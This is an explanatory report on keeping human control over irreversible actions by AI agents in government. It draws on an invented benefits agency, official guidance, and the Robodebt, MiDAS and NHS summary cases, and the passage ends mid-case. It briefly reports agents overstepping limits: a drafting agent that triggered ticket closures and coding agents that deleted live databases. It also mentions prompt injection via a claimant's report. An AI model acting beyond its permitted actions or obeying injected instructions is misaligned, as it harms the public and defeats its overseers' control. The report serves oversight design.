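# Meaningful Human Control over Irreversible Actions by AI Systems in Government

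## What does it mean for an AI system to act in a government workflow?

An AI agent is a computer system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through other software. For some years public bodies have used AI to answer questions, sort applications and draft text, with staff deciding what to do with the results. Several governments now run, test or plan agents that also act on the results by changing an official record, sending a letter, closing a case or starting a payment. Some of these governments tell their agencies to have a person approve an action beforehand if nobody can fully undo its effects within a set period. Whether that person has any control or merely clicks a button depends a good deal on how the agent works and what it may do alone.

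The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes agentic AI from generative AI, which produces text or images on request. An agentic system can attempt a course of action rather than only describe it. Benefits agencies have calculated payments with rule-based programs for decades, and the UK government's guidance note *Integrated Agents* classes such traditional tools as "software agents", which usually contain no AI. In the same note, an AI agent relies on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it, to plan and choose tools. A rule-based program follows steps that a programmer fixed beforehand, while an AI agent can take a message in somebody's own words and decide the steps itself, so its operators cannot list in advance everything it will do.

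### An invented benefits agency

The example throughout is an invented benefits agency. Claimants must report changes in their circumstances, such as a new job, a new address, or a child leaving home. The agency's AI agent handles 2,000 of these reports a day. It reads each report, updates the claimant's record, and sends a letter that changes a payment or demands money back.

The update and its letter count as one proposed action. If 1% of proposed actions are wrong, that makes 20 wrong actions a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 working days. The 1% is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The rate at a real agency could be much higher or lower, and would probably differ between a change of address and a change in earnings.

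Suppose a claimant writes that two months ago she took a cleaning job that pays 400 a month, and the agent enters 400 a week. The payment system uses the earnings figure in the record, so her benefit falls. She then receives a letter requesting repayment of two months of benefit that she was entitled to. The agency's computers have not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since each program correctly processed the number it received.

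### From text to action

Most agents built on language models share the same parts. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), starts its breakdown with the model, which interprets the input and plans what to do. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits ("process changes of circumstances; pass suspected fraud to a caseworker"). Memory holds information from earlier steps or earlier cases. Tools connect the agent to other systems, such as the claimant database or the service that prints letters, and protocols standardise how agents exchange messages with tools and with each other. All these parts operate within controls, including access rights and human approvals, and a log records what happened.

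The model itself only produces text. Text becomes action through a tool call, a request by the agent to another program. In the benefits agency a call runs roughly like this:

1. The software that surrounds the model gives it the instructions, the claimant's report, and a description of each available tool with the inputs that the tool needs.
2. The model generates a request in a fixed format. It names a tool, say "update record", and supplies the inputs: the claimant's number, the field for earnings, the new value.
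3. The surrounding software recognises the request, checks that the agent has permission to make it, and passes it to the database.
4. The database makes the change and returns a result, which the surrounding software adds to the text that the model receives next.

The cycle then repeats, with the letter service as the next tool, until the model reports the task as finished or the software stops it. In *Actions, skills and modes*, Pete Kowalczyk of AI Studio, a UK government team, describes the same cycle from the designer's side. The experimental agent in that piece "thinks, plans, acts and reflects", and adapts its behaviour as it goes. The gap between the second and third steps matters most for control, because the request is complete but has not been carried out, so software can hold it until a person has looked at it.

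According to IMDA, an agent can call a tool that does not exist, call the wrong tool, or call the right tool with the wrong input. A call to a non-existent tool usually just fails. A wrong input is more troublesome for a public body, because a well-formed request with a wrong number passes every technical check, as the cleaner's earnings did. Errors can also start outside the agency. Hidden instructions in a claimant's report can steer an agent into actions its operators never intended, an attack known as prompt injection.

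Some agents, called "computer use" agents, click and type on a screen instead of choosing from a list of separate tools, and can do anything a staff member could do on the same computer. The agency then doesn't have to connect old systems one by one. But the agent's requests are harder to sort by effect, since a click may open a record or close a case depending on where it lands.

### Reading, drafting and changing state

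An agent can use its tools to read, draft or take state-changing actions. Reading includes looking up a record or searching the rules. Drafting produces text or a proposed entry that stays inside the workflow until someone uses it. A state-changing action alters a system or reaches a person. The Government of Canada lists sending, publishing, approving, spending and updating records as examples.

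In the benefits agency, most of the work on a report is reading and drafting. The agent opens the report, fetches the claimant's record, finds the rule on part-time earnings, and drafts a new entry and a letter. Errors in these steps need not affect the claimant, though reading can still do harm if the agent opens files it has no reason to see. Of perhaps half a dozen steps, only updating the record and sending the letter change state. Requiring approval for those two steps does not slow the rest of the agent's work.

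People who act for others already seem to separate planning from doing. For Downs's *What human agency can teach us about designing agentic AI systems*, AI Studio researchers interviewed carers, advisers, teachers, birth doulas and charity workers about how they take on tasks for someone else. This separation was one of the recurring patterns, with plans and notes that the other person could inspect, change or drop before any commitment. The research is qualitative and covers human helpers, so it doesn't show that a software agent with the same separation makes fewer mistakes. The team has still used the idea in its designs. In the Government Digital Service's *How might AI agents make work visible?*, the basic unit is a task, meaning one clear action, such as updating an address, that an agent could carry out with the user's permission.

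An AI system meant only to draft can still end up taking actions. A Government of Canada guide gives an illustrative case of an agent designed to sort service requests and draft replies. Certain reply and routing functions in the ticketing system automatically marked requests as resolved, and during a surge in demand the agent began to trigger closures. Some clients got incomplete service, and staff had to reopen their cases. In the guide's remedy, the agent cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status, and any attempt to close a ticket pauses the agent and alerts the team. An agency therefore has to classify an action by its effect in the receiving system, whatever the tool is called. In the benefits agency, for example, "save earnings" changes what the claimant receives next month, even though the name suggests clerical work.

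### Degrees of autonomy

Two agents with identical tools can differ greatly in how much they do unsupervised. IMDA therefore distinguishes an agent's action space (the tools, data and actions open to it) from its autonomy (the degree to which it decides for itself how to proceed). A programming agent that can search and read every file but change none has a small action space and considerable autonomy. One that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has a larger action space but less autonomy. An agency could shrink the benefits agent's action space by removing its access to the letter service, or reduce its autonomy by keeping that access but requiring a caseworker to approve each letter.

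The Government of Canada uses the example of scheduling a meeting to illustrate four levels of autonomy. An "assistive" system suggests times, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. A "semi-autonomous" system proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval. A user can tell a "high autonomy" system to arrange a meeting with three named colleagues next week, and it does so under permissions granted beforehand, logs its actions and notifies the user. A system with "adaptive autonomy" monitors the participants' calendars, proposes or makes changes within set limits, and passes exceptions to a person.

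The same levels apply to the benefits agency, where the stakes are higher. A first-level system would point the caseworker to the relevant rule. A second-level system would draft the new record entry and the letter, then hold both until the caseworker approves them. A third-level system would update the record, send the letter and tell the caseworker afterwards. A fourth-level system might monitor employers' earnings data and reopen awards without any report from the claimant. The biggest step is from the second level to the third, because from the third level on, the letter can reach the claimant before anyone at the agency has read it.

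A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop acts by itself as a person watches and can intervene. Canada's second level has a human in the loop. The third has a human on the loop only if someone reads the notifications and can still intervene, which is easier for a meeting scheduled for next week than for a letter already in the post.

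A human can also be in the loop to different degrees. In the closest arrangement that IMDA describes, a person approves every action. In the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and a person can take over at any time. In the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. In the loosest, it needs no approval, though staff may audit its actions later. The benefits agency could truthfully claim to have a human in the loop under either the second or the third arrangement. Under the second, all 2,000 of its daily updates would wait for a person, while under the third, perhaps only large repayment demands would, and the cleaner's letter might well go out without anyone at the agency reading it.

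### What runs and what governments have announced

The benefits agent goes further than any of the deployments below, most of which either respond to a citizen's request or help staff with internal paperwork. None of the published accounts describes an agent that cuts a claimant's payment or demands money back by itself.

Ukraine has one of the clearest cases of an agent in public use. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reports in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) that the assistant in the state's Diia app issues residence certificates for adults and children in response to a chat message, in addition to the income certificates already available on the web portal. It also notifies people of traffic fines unprompted and supplies a payment link. The service was in open beta testing in May 2026. The OECD's policy database entry, *Diia.AI* (2026), distinguishes the assistant from a chatbot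 because it acts on the request. A user who requests a certificate can see at once if it is wrong. The fine notice is closer to the benefits letter because it concerns money owed and reaches a person who did not ask for it, but that person still makes the payment.

Japan's Digital Agency has added an agent function to Gennai, a platform. About 180,000 civil servants have access to the platform, but this figure doesn't measure how many use the agent. UA.News' *Japan adds AI agent to platform for 180,000 civil servants*, relaying The Japan Times, gives the example of an agent that prepares meeting minutes, summarises them and distributes them among departments. Distributing them is a modest state-changing action.

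Caseworkers in California are piloting an assistant that fills in benefit applications. The public benefit corporation Nava and the nonprofit Amplifi built it. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports positive early feedback from local social workers. The setting is similar to that of the invented agency, although here the agent helps a person claim benefits.

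The United Arab Emirates unveiled four AI agents in May 2026 for government procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Khaleej Times' *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services* (2026) also reports a target of moving half of all government services and operations to AI-powered systems within two years. The announcement is weak evidence that the agents are in routine use, and their stated purposes (faster purchasing, shorter audits) don't specify what they are allowed to change without human involvement.

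Evidence on the use of AI agents in the United States government is mixed. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* found several tools labelled "agentic" in the Department of Health and Human Services' 2025 inventory, where more than half of all listed AI uses were still in a pilot or earlier phase. In October 2026 Google released a preview of a platform for multistep government work, and MeriTalk's *Google Launches Gemini for Government Services, With HHS Among Early Users* (2026) names the same department and the state of Missouri as early users. In November, however, Amy Gleason, a senior federal technology official, said that the department's employees lacked agent capabilities in their everyday tools. Both accounts could be true if a few teams are running trials while most staff have only a chat window. Gleason also discussed America.gov,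 a federal information site launched on 29 September. MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* reports that performing work for users is a later step for the site.

The British plans are the most specific about official records, though they have not yet been carried out. In August 2025 the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home* proposed an optional agent that could change the address on a digital driving licence, register someone with a new doctor and put them on the right electoral roll. Trials would start with jobs and skills, and a national rollout could follow from late 2027 if each stage succeeded. In January 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose the AI company Anthropic to help build an assistant for jobseekers, with a pilot expected later that year, according to the department's *Top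 British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Anthropic describes it as an agentic system that will guide people through government processes as well as answer their questions.

GOV.UK Chat became available to the British public in the government's app in May 2026. It uses official guidance to answer questions, according to DSIT's *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, so it belongs with the systems that read and draft. In *GOV.UK app*, a look back at the app's first year published on 1 July, Leanne Cummings, who directs GOV.UK's products and services, described agentic AI as something her teams were still exploring (Cummings, 2026). A comparable project in United States benefits administration is at an early stage. Anthropic and the civic technology group Code for America plan tools that may answer policy questions, draft communications and help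 staff to review eligibility documents (Government Technology, 2026).

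## Which actions are irreversible?

The State of Oklahoma's *Use of AI Agents and Agentic Systems Standard*, in force since 30 July 2026, has an unusually exact definition: an action is irreversible if no "documented rollback or remediation procedure" can fully reverse its effects within a defined period. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, while remediation is broader and could include paying back money. Agencies have to classify the actions open to an agent as reversible, conditionally reversible or irreversible. The standard defines only the last class, so each agency has to decide what "conditionally reversible" means.

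The definition concerns the effects of an action, so restoring an old value in a database does not make a change reversible if somebody has already received the new value. The definition also requires a documented procedure for undoing the action, because a method that only one engineer knows is of little use when she is away. Two agencies with the same software could therefore classify the same action differently if only one has written down how to undo it.

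IMDA, the Singapore authority, lists permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples of irreversible actions, but does not define the term. In its advice on assessing risk, it adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers "downstream obligations", as a contract or a sale does. An agent can easily move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but an email to someone outside the organisation is harder to take back.

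The Government of Canada expects a review step before any state-changing action unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is "trivially reversible". It does not define that phrase, but a natural reading is that one staff member can undo the action immediately, before anyone outside the team notices it.

All three governments consider what happens after the database changes. They would probably all classify a draft letter as reversible and a permanently deleted file as irreversible, but they differ over the cases in between. Suppose undoing a mistaken merger of two records takes two caseworkers three days, and the agency has allowed itself a week. The merger is reversible under Oklahoma's definition, but hardly anyone would call it trivially reversible. IMDA lists payments as irreversible, while Oklahoma's definition treats a payment as reversible if the agency can get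 the money back in time. Canada also recognises that the law may block a reversal that the software allows, and asks for legal reviews to find such cases.

### Four ways an action can be beyond recall

In a benefits office, irreversibility has at least four causes, and an agency needs different evidence to detect each of them.

The most obvious cause of irreversibility is technical. The old data no longer exist because the agent deleted a file that nobody had backed up, or overwrote a field in a system that keeps only the latest value. An engineer can usually find out whether such an action can be undone by trying to restore a test record.

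If an action reveals information to someone, the disclosure can't be undone. If the agent emails a claimant's new address to the former partner she has moved away from, the agency can correct the record, restore a backup and apologise, but he will still know where she lives.

The law can also prevent an action from being reversed. If claimants have a month to challenge a decision and the agent sends it to an old address, staff can reprint the letter at any time, but the right to challenge the decision may have lapsed after a month. Some appeal systems accept a late challenge for a good reason, but even then the caseworker may have no power to restore the right.

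An action becomes practically irreversible when other people rely on it. The cleaner whose monthly earnings the agent entered as weekly might borrow money to meet the repayment demand, or quit her job. A refund two months later would correct her account with the agency, but it wouldn't cover the interest on the loan or get her job back. Staff find this kind of irreversibility hardest to see because its consequences don't appear in the agency's records.

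A single action can face several of these obstacles. In the cleaner's case, staff can restore the earnings figure in seconds, but she has already read the letter, her time to challenge it is running out, and she may have begun to repay. An agency that asked only whether its database keeps old versions would classify the whole action as reversible.

### The recovery window

Many actions start out reversible and become irreversible later. The recovery window is the period in which the agency can still undo an action's effects. It closes when the first of the four obstacles appears. If the agency keeps backups for thirty days but a payment based on a wrong figure goes out after ten, the window is ten days.

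Suppose the agent changes the cleaner's earnings on the 3rd of the month. The printing contractor collects the letters that evening, and the next benefit payment goes out on the 28th. Staff have more than three weeks to correct the record before she receives too little money, but only a few hours to stop the letter. Because the update and its letter count as one proposed action, the shorter deadline applies to both.

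Someone must notice and correct an error before the window closes. Correcting the earnings figure takes minutes, but noticing the error is harder. The cleaner is best placed to spot it, but she learns of it from the letter, when it is too late to stop the letter.

Oklahoma lets the agency choose the length of the period, and a long period can make the definition meaningless. An agency that chose a year could class a stopped payment as reversible because it can pay the arrears within that time, even if the claimant needed the money for rent due next week. A more defensible period ends on the first date when the claimant, or anyone else, is likely to act on the result. The agency can sometimes delay that date, for example by holding letters overnight before sending them to the printer.

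### Classifying the actions of a benefits agency

The table applies these tests to the invented agency. An action is "conditionally reversible" if staff can fully undo its effects by acting before a particular event. The classifications are judgments, and some would change with a different database or appeals law.

| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Reversible | The draft stays inside the workflow, and staff can delete it. |
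| Add an internal note to a record | Reversible | The system keeps the earlier version, and no payment or letter depends on the note. |
| Edit an address, with version history | Conditionally reversible | Staff can restore the old address in seconds, but only until a letter goes to the wrong house. |
| Change an earnings figure | Conditionally reversible | Staff can correct it without loss to the claimant until the next payment run uses it. |
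| Merge two claimants' records | Conditionally reversible | Staff can separate them while the system still holds both originals. Entries added after the merger may belong to either person. |
| Delete a file | Conditionally reversible | Staff can recover it until the system overwrites the backup. Without a backup, the deletion is irreversible at once. |
| Close a case | Conditionally reversible | Staff can reopen it, unless the claimant has missed a deadline or made other arrangements in the meantime. |
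| Stop a payment | Conditionally reversible | Staff can restart it before the payment date. Later arrears replace the money but do not undo a missed rent payment. |
| Make a payment | Conditionally reversible, briefly | Staff can cancel it before it leaves the agency. Afterwards, recovery depends on the recipient and on the agency's own persistence. |
| Send a letter | Irreversible | The claimant reads it and may act on it. A second letter can correct the first but cannot withdraw it. |
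| Send a record to another public body | Irreversible | The recipient may copy it or act on it, and the agency cannot inspect every copy. |

The payment row is the most debatable, because a finance department could argue that its powers to recover debts make every payment reversible. An audit of the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits in the United States, suggests more caution. The SSA Office of Inspector General's *SSA Has Opportunities to Potentially Recover an Estimated $106 Million in Overpayments* (2026) found that, in nearly half of the sampled cases involving beneficiaries who had died, the SSA had not followed its own policies for recovering the money. Recovery from a living claimant is probably easier, because the agency can deduct the debt from future payments. Under Oklahoma's definition, reversibility depends on whether a documented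 procedure can reverse the effects, so an agency could classify payments as reversible even if it never recovers much of the money.

### A living person recorded as dead

The Social Security Administration's master database of Social Security numbers, the Numident, includes dates of death and sometimes records a living person as dead. Removing the date is a small edit that the agency makes thousands of times a year, but whether the error is reversible depends on more than the database.

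SSA OIG's *Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (2026) describes the two ways this mistake starts. A technician may type the wrong number while recording a genuine death, or the SSA may receive a false report, for instance from a relative, a bank, another government agency or the person who manages the beneficiary's money. The process the auditors describe doesn't involve AI, but an AI agent with permission to enter a date of death could set off the same chain of events.

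The Social Security Advisory Board's *Social Security and the Death Master File* (2019) explains how the error spreads:

1. The SSA generally enters the death when the report arrives. If the person receives benefits, it stops them. For a report from a less reliable source, such as a neighbour, it first obtains proof that the beneficiary has died.
2. It copies its death reports from the Numident into an extract called the Death Master File.
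3. Other benefit agencies, banks and identity-checking companies use the file to decide whether they are dealing with a living person.
4. A bank may then close the person's account, a lender may refuse credit, and an employer may turn down a job application.

The SSA collects death reports to run its own benefit programmes, and it obtains proof for only some of the reports. A report that is good enough for that purpose may not be good enough for a bank to close an account. The Board criticises users of the file who don't check reports themselves.

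When the Social Security Administration (SSA) discovers that it has recorded a living person as dead, it removes the death from the Numident, and thereby from the Death Master File, and updates the payment records. Under its *Disclosure Without Consent to Recipients of the Death Master File* (2020), it also sends the corrected data to the file's recipients, whom it has warned that it does not guarantee the file's accuracy. The person gets a letter explaining the error to show to creditors, mortgage companies, medical providers and other agencies. The letter is needed because correcting the Numident does not reliably change what others believe.

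Copies were even harder to correct in the past. In 2008, SSA OIG reported that customers could buy the complete file for $1,725 and monthly updates for another $2,600. The corrections came with the updates, so a customer who bought only the file kept every mistake in it. Some customers also put the data on the internet for free. By 2019, users had to sign an agreement meant to protect living people from false reports, but the Advisory Board noted that some signatories broke the rules.

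The error is rare as a share of all deaths recorded. The SSA entered 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and found 12,504 of them to be wrong, or 0.22%, according to SSA OIG's 2026 audit. In 2019 the Advisory Board put the number of people affected at 7,000 to 12,000 a year, when the SSA was correcting about a third of 1% of some 2.9 million reports. The rate seems to have fallen since then, but the number of people affected has not. These figures include only the mistakes the SSA has discovered, so the true totals are probably somewhat higher. In *Social Security Provides Update about its Death Record* (2025), the SSA calls its records highly accurate but concedes that a false entry can be devastating and that proving the error "will always seem too long and challenging".

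Corrections of false death records are often incomplete. SSA OIG identified 24,219 beneficiaries who had at least one false death record between 2020 and 2024, and checked a random sample of 175. In 78 cases, technicians had removed the death without documenting why it had been recorded or why they were removing it, although policy requires them to document both. In two others, they had not updated the payment records to restart benefits. If the same person is falsely reported dead again, the next technician may find no explanation of the first report.

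The effects of being wrongly listed as dead last longer for some people than for others. An older press article carried by Consumer Watchdog describes a retired couple who got their benefits back within two months of discovering the mistake, although the husband's name was on the death list from 2002 until at least 2008. It also describes a Nashville woman who was put on the list in 1999 and could not get a mortgage. WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, reported on a man who learned of his supposed death from his insurance company's condolence letter. The SSA cut off his benefits, and at his next doctor's visit he found out that his insurance had been cancelled too. Reporters look for striking cases, so these are weak evidence about the typical case, but they show that the harm can continue after benefits are restored.

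A false date of death is therefore conditionally reversible until the SSA next distributes the file, and irreversible afterwards. The benefits agency should classify the same entry by when it next exchanges data with other bodies. If the exchange runs every night and an agent marks a living claimant as dead at four in the afternoon, staff have a few hours to correct the entry.

### Recalled emails and untraceable edits

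Email programs can make it unclear whether a message has been sent. Some offer an "undo" button that works for a few seconds, during which the program holds the message back and nothing reaches the recipient. A recall request is made after the message has arrived. It may remove an unread message from a mailbox inside the same organisation, but it generally cannot remove one from a claimant's private mailbox, and the request may even draw attention to the message.

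If a recall removes the message before anyone has read it, the agency has effectively undone the action. But staff often can't tell whether the recall worked in time. The recipient may have seen the first lines in a notification, or a forwarding rule may have sent a copy elsewhere. An agency planning its controls has to classify the action before it knows whether a recall will work, so it should treat external email as irreversible. Where a full undo is not possible, the Canadian guide suggests withdrawing or adjusting the action, or notifying people.

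Many small edits may be hard to reverse as a set even when each one is easy to reverse. Suppose every wrong action at the benefits agency is a misreading like the cleaner's. At 20 a day, the agent makes a thousand such errors in 50 working days, while processing 100,000 reports. The database keeps the earlier version of every record, so a caseworker can repair each error in about a minute once they know which thousand records are wrong.

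But nobody knows which 1,000 of the 100,000 changes are wrong. Wrong figures look much like correct ones, and the log records only that the agent changed the earnings field. Checking all 100,000 changes against the original reports, at three minutes each, would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of work for one caseworker. Searching for sudden jumps in earnings would reduce the number to check, but it would also flag some claimants who really have found better jobs. Restoring the whole database to its state 50 days earlier would remove the errors, but also 99,000 correct updates and everything the caseworkers had entered since then. Meanwhile, payments continue, and the recovery window closes for more claimants.

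An agency has to classify series of actions as well as single actions, and ask whether it could find the errors as well as fix them. The Canadian guide lists bulk updates and mass emails as ways a small mistake can escalate quickly. Limiting how many changes an agent may make before someone checks a sample would at least keep the search for errors manageable.

### Irreversible and severe

Irreversibility concerns whether anyone can reverse an action, while severity is the amount of harm the action does if nobody reverses it. The two often occur together, as when a bank closes the account of a person wrongly recorded as dead, and people often use "irreversible" as a stronger word for "serious".

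Suppose the agent sends 500 letters that give the office's closing time as 5:30 instead of 5:00. Nobody can unsend them, but the only harm is a few wasted journeys. Suppose instead that on a Monday a faulty instruction leads the agent to stop benefits for all the agency's claimants. If nobody intervened, thousands of households would go without money. But the payments are not due until Friday, no letters have gone out, and the system has kept the earlier settings. An engineer restores those settings on Tuesday, and the claimants never hear about it.

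IMDA lists high-stakes actions separately from irreversible ones, so either can be a reason to require approval. Its examples of high-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and making final decisions in medicine or law. Canada exempts an action from review only if it has a low impact and is trivially reversible. Read literally, this exemption would not cover the 500 letters about the closing time, so they would need a review step. That is cautious, but it uses reviewers' time on harmless letters.

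Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company whose experience IMDA describes, scores each type of internal IT request for severity and for reversibility. It also asks whether a person could realistically review each step. It then assigns the requests to three tiers:

- Low severity and fully reversible, about 60% of requests. The agent handles these without an engineer's approval.
- Moderate severity and partly reversible, about 30%. An engineer has to approve the agent's proposed fix.
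- High severity and limited reversibility, about 10%. The agent does not touch these.

Severity and irreversibility rise together from tier to tier, so the scheme has no obvious place for an action that is harmless but irreversible, or grave but reversible. The first tier includes access requests, which Dayos regards as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw a mistaken permission within a minute, but the employee may already have read the file.

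## What harm have automated notices and record changes done?

Australia and the US state of Michigan both used software to find supposed benefit overpayments and send large numbers of letters demanding the money back. Both later had to refund people they had wrongly accused.

Both systems were rule-based programs, not AI agents. Three more recent cases involve language models. One model drafted a false diagnosis that a British doctors' practice then filed, and two coding agents deleted private companies' live databases. None of the five cases involves an AI agent run by a public body, so each applies only in part to the benefits agency. The cases also became known because something went wrong, so they can show how harm happens but not how often.

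Some of the damage in these cases was repairable. The rest is residual loss, the harm that remains after someone finds the error and reverses whatever can be undone.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran in several versions from 2015 to late 2019. The department had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the annual figures that employers gave the tax office. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes how this worked before Robodebt in an overview quoted at length in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw. If the figures differed, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, where necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

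Robodebt turned the difference into a debt unless the recipient could disprove it:

1. Software compared the two figures, and a letter told the recipient to go online and explain any difference.
2. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain the difference, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
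3. In each fortnight where the average exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department could add a 10% penalty.
4. The department deducted the debt from current benefits or demanded repayment from former recipients. It could also use debt collectors and take tax refunds.

Suppose a man earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost his job, and claimed benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging his earnings over the year gives A$500 for each of the 26 fortnights. If that is more than he can earn before his benefit is reduced, the software calculates an overpayment for each of the 13 fortnights he claimed. He owes nothing, because the law based his entitlement on what he actually earned in each fortnight.

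The department removed the officers' checks because the predicted savings depended on it. It also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. A whistleblower claimed that the remaining officers could not check the results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes this claim and the Commission's view that the later introduction of a manual check tacitly confirmed some of the staff's concerns.

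That left recipients to do the checking, which was hard for many of them. The department asked about earnings from up to five years before, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also sent some letters to old addresses. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the Commission concluded that about 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

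Putting the officers back would not have been enough to prevent unlawful debts. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff relied on the same tax data to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the legislation, and the Commission found that the scheme did not comply with the law on calculating income, according to a summary published by APRA (2024), an Australian financial regulator. Officers who had to accept averaged income would still have approved unlawful debts, though more slowly, and perhaps more of them would have objected.

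In September 2016 the scheme expanded from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many people as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online version. The government later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

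Further redress followed the refunds. The prime minister apologised in June 2020. A year later the Federal Court approved a class action settlement of A$112 million, covering interest and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Commission had uncovered evidence that the first settlement did not take into account. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history if the court approved it.

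The court did so on 23 June 2026. The broadcaster SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the money. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments are expected to start in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the online system launched.

No settlement can undo the worst of the harm. The Commission reported that a number of people with alleged debts under the scheme had died by suicide, and that neither responsible department reviewed its debt-raising as a whole in response. It also found that the scheme had made many people feel like criminals. Its 57 recommendations included a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body to audit automated decisions. According to an April opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), nothing had changed on either.

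### MiDAS

Michigan had made a similar mistake three years earlier. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether claimants had committed fraud. The agency also used it to search older claims, some from as far back as 2007.

Averaging was again the main fault. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and claimants by the week. A woman who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $400 every week, including the nine in which she claimed benefits. MiDAS would treat her as having hidden her wages. A fraud finding is also more serious than a debt finding because it implies that the claimant intended to mislead, which an average cannot show.

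The state later acknowledged that the system had automatically imposed large fines and penalties and that no person had double-checked its conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. Claimants could appeal, but many did not learn of the accusation in time, so the lapsed right of appeal described in the previous section occurred here across a whole state. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

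The often quoted error rate of 93% covers only a first review of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). In a later review of 28,000 cases, the agency had overturned 6,872 of the first 14,454 it examined, or 47.5%, according to the State of Michigan (2017). If that rate held for the rest, about 68% of the fraud findings in the two groups combined were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives 85% for the completed review, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier numbers.

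A reversal also does not prove that a claimant was honest. Of the later reversals, 72% involved averaged wages. The agency reversed those findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Some of these claimants may have hidden wages that the agency could no longer prove. But the agency should have had that proof before accusing anyone, and even by the lowest figure, nearly half of the findings were reversed.

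The completed review covered 62,784 cases and 49,910 people. According to the State of Michigan (2022), the state had taken wages, tax refunds and other assets from people without due process. It ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and announced refunds of $20.8 million two years later.

Compensation took much longer. In early 2017, the state settled a lawsuit brought by the United Auto Workers union and others, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval fifteen months later. By then the claimants had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan (2024).

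The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving automated systems, records that claimants could receive compensation from the settlement only if the state had seized their assets on or after 9 March 2015. Someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 might get the refund back but would receive no compensation from the settlement. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that Jennifer Lord, the lawyer who filed the suit, fears that some people with older claims may have no remedy at all.

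### What carries over to an AI agent

Like the invented benefits agent, Robodebt and MiDAS changed the recorded amount a person owed and sent a demand based on it. Starting to collect before anyone has checked the figures is dangerous however the software calculated them.

An AI agent's errors might affect far fewer people than Robodebt's and still be harder to find. Robodebt made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, and averaging left a trace in the calculation. Once the government accepted that averaging was wrong, it could identify the affected debts and reduce them all to zero. The benefits agent's thousand wrong earnings figures shared no similar trace that could be used to identify them.

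A fixed rule is also easier to examine before launch. A lawyer can read "divide annual income by 26" and object, as government lawyers did in 2014. Because an agent's misreadings can't be known in advance, agencies have to rely more on checks of its individual actions.

### A false diagnosis in an NHS record

A man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the likely cause to an AI-written summary in his medical record. His medical practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that reads incoming documents and proposes a summary and medical codes for a person to check.

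The patient had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary left this out and attributed chest pain and shortness of breath to probable heart disease. It also added a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes and a list of medicines with doses, and gave the hospital an obviously fake address, "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke for the NHS, said that a medical summariser (a member of staff who condenses documents for patients' records) noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version by accident. The summariser had the necessary information and competence and reached the right conclusion, but the false diagnosis still entered the record.

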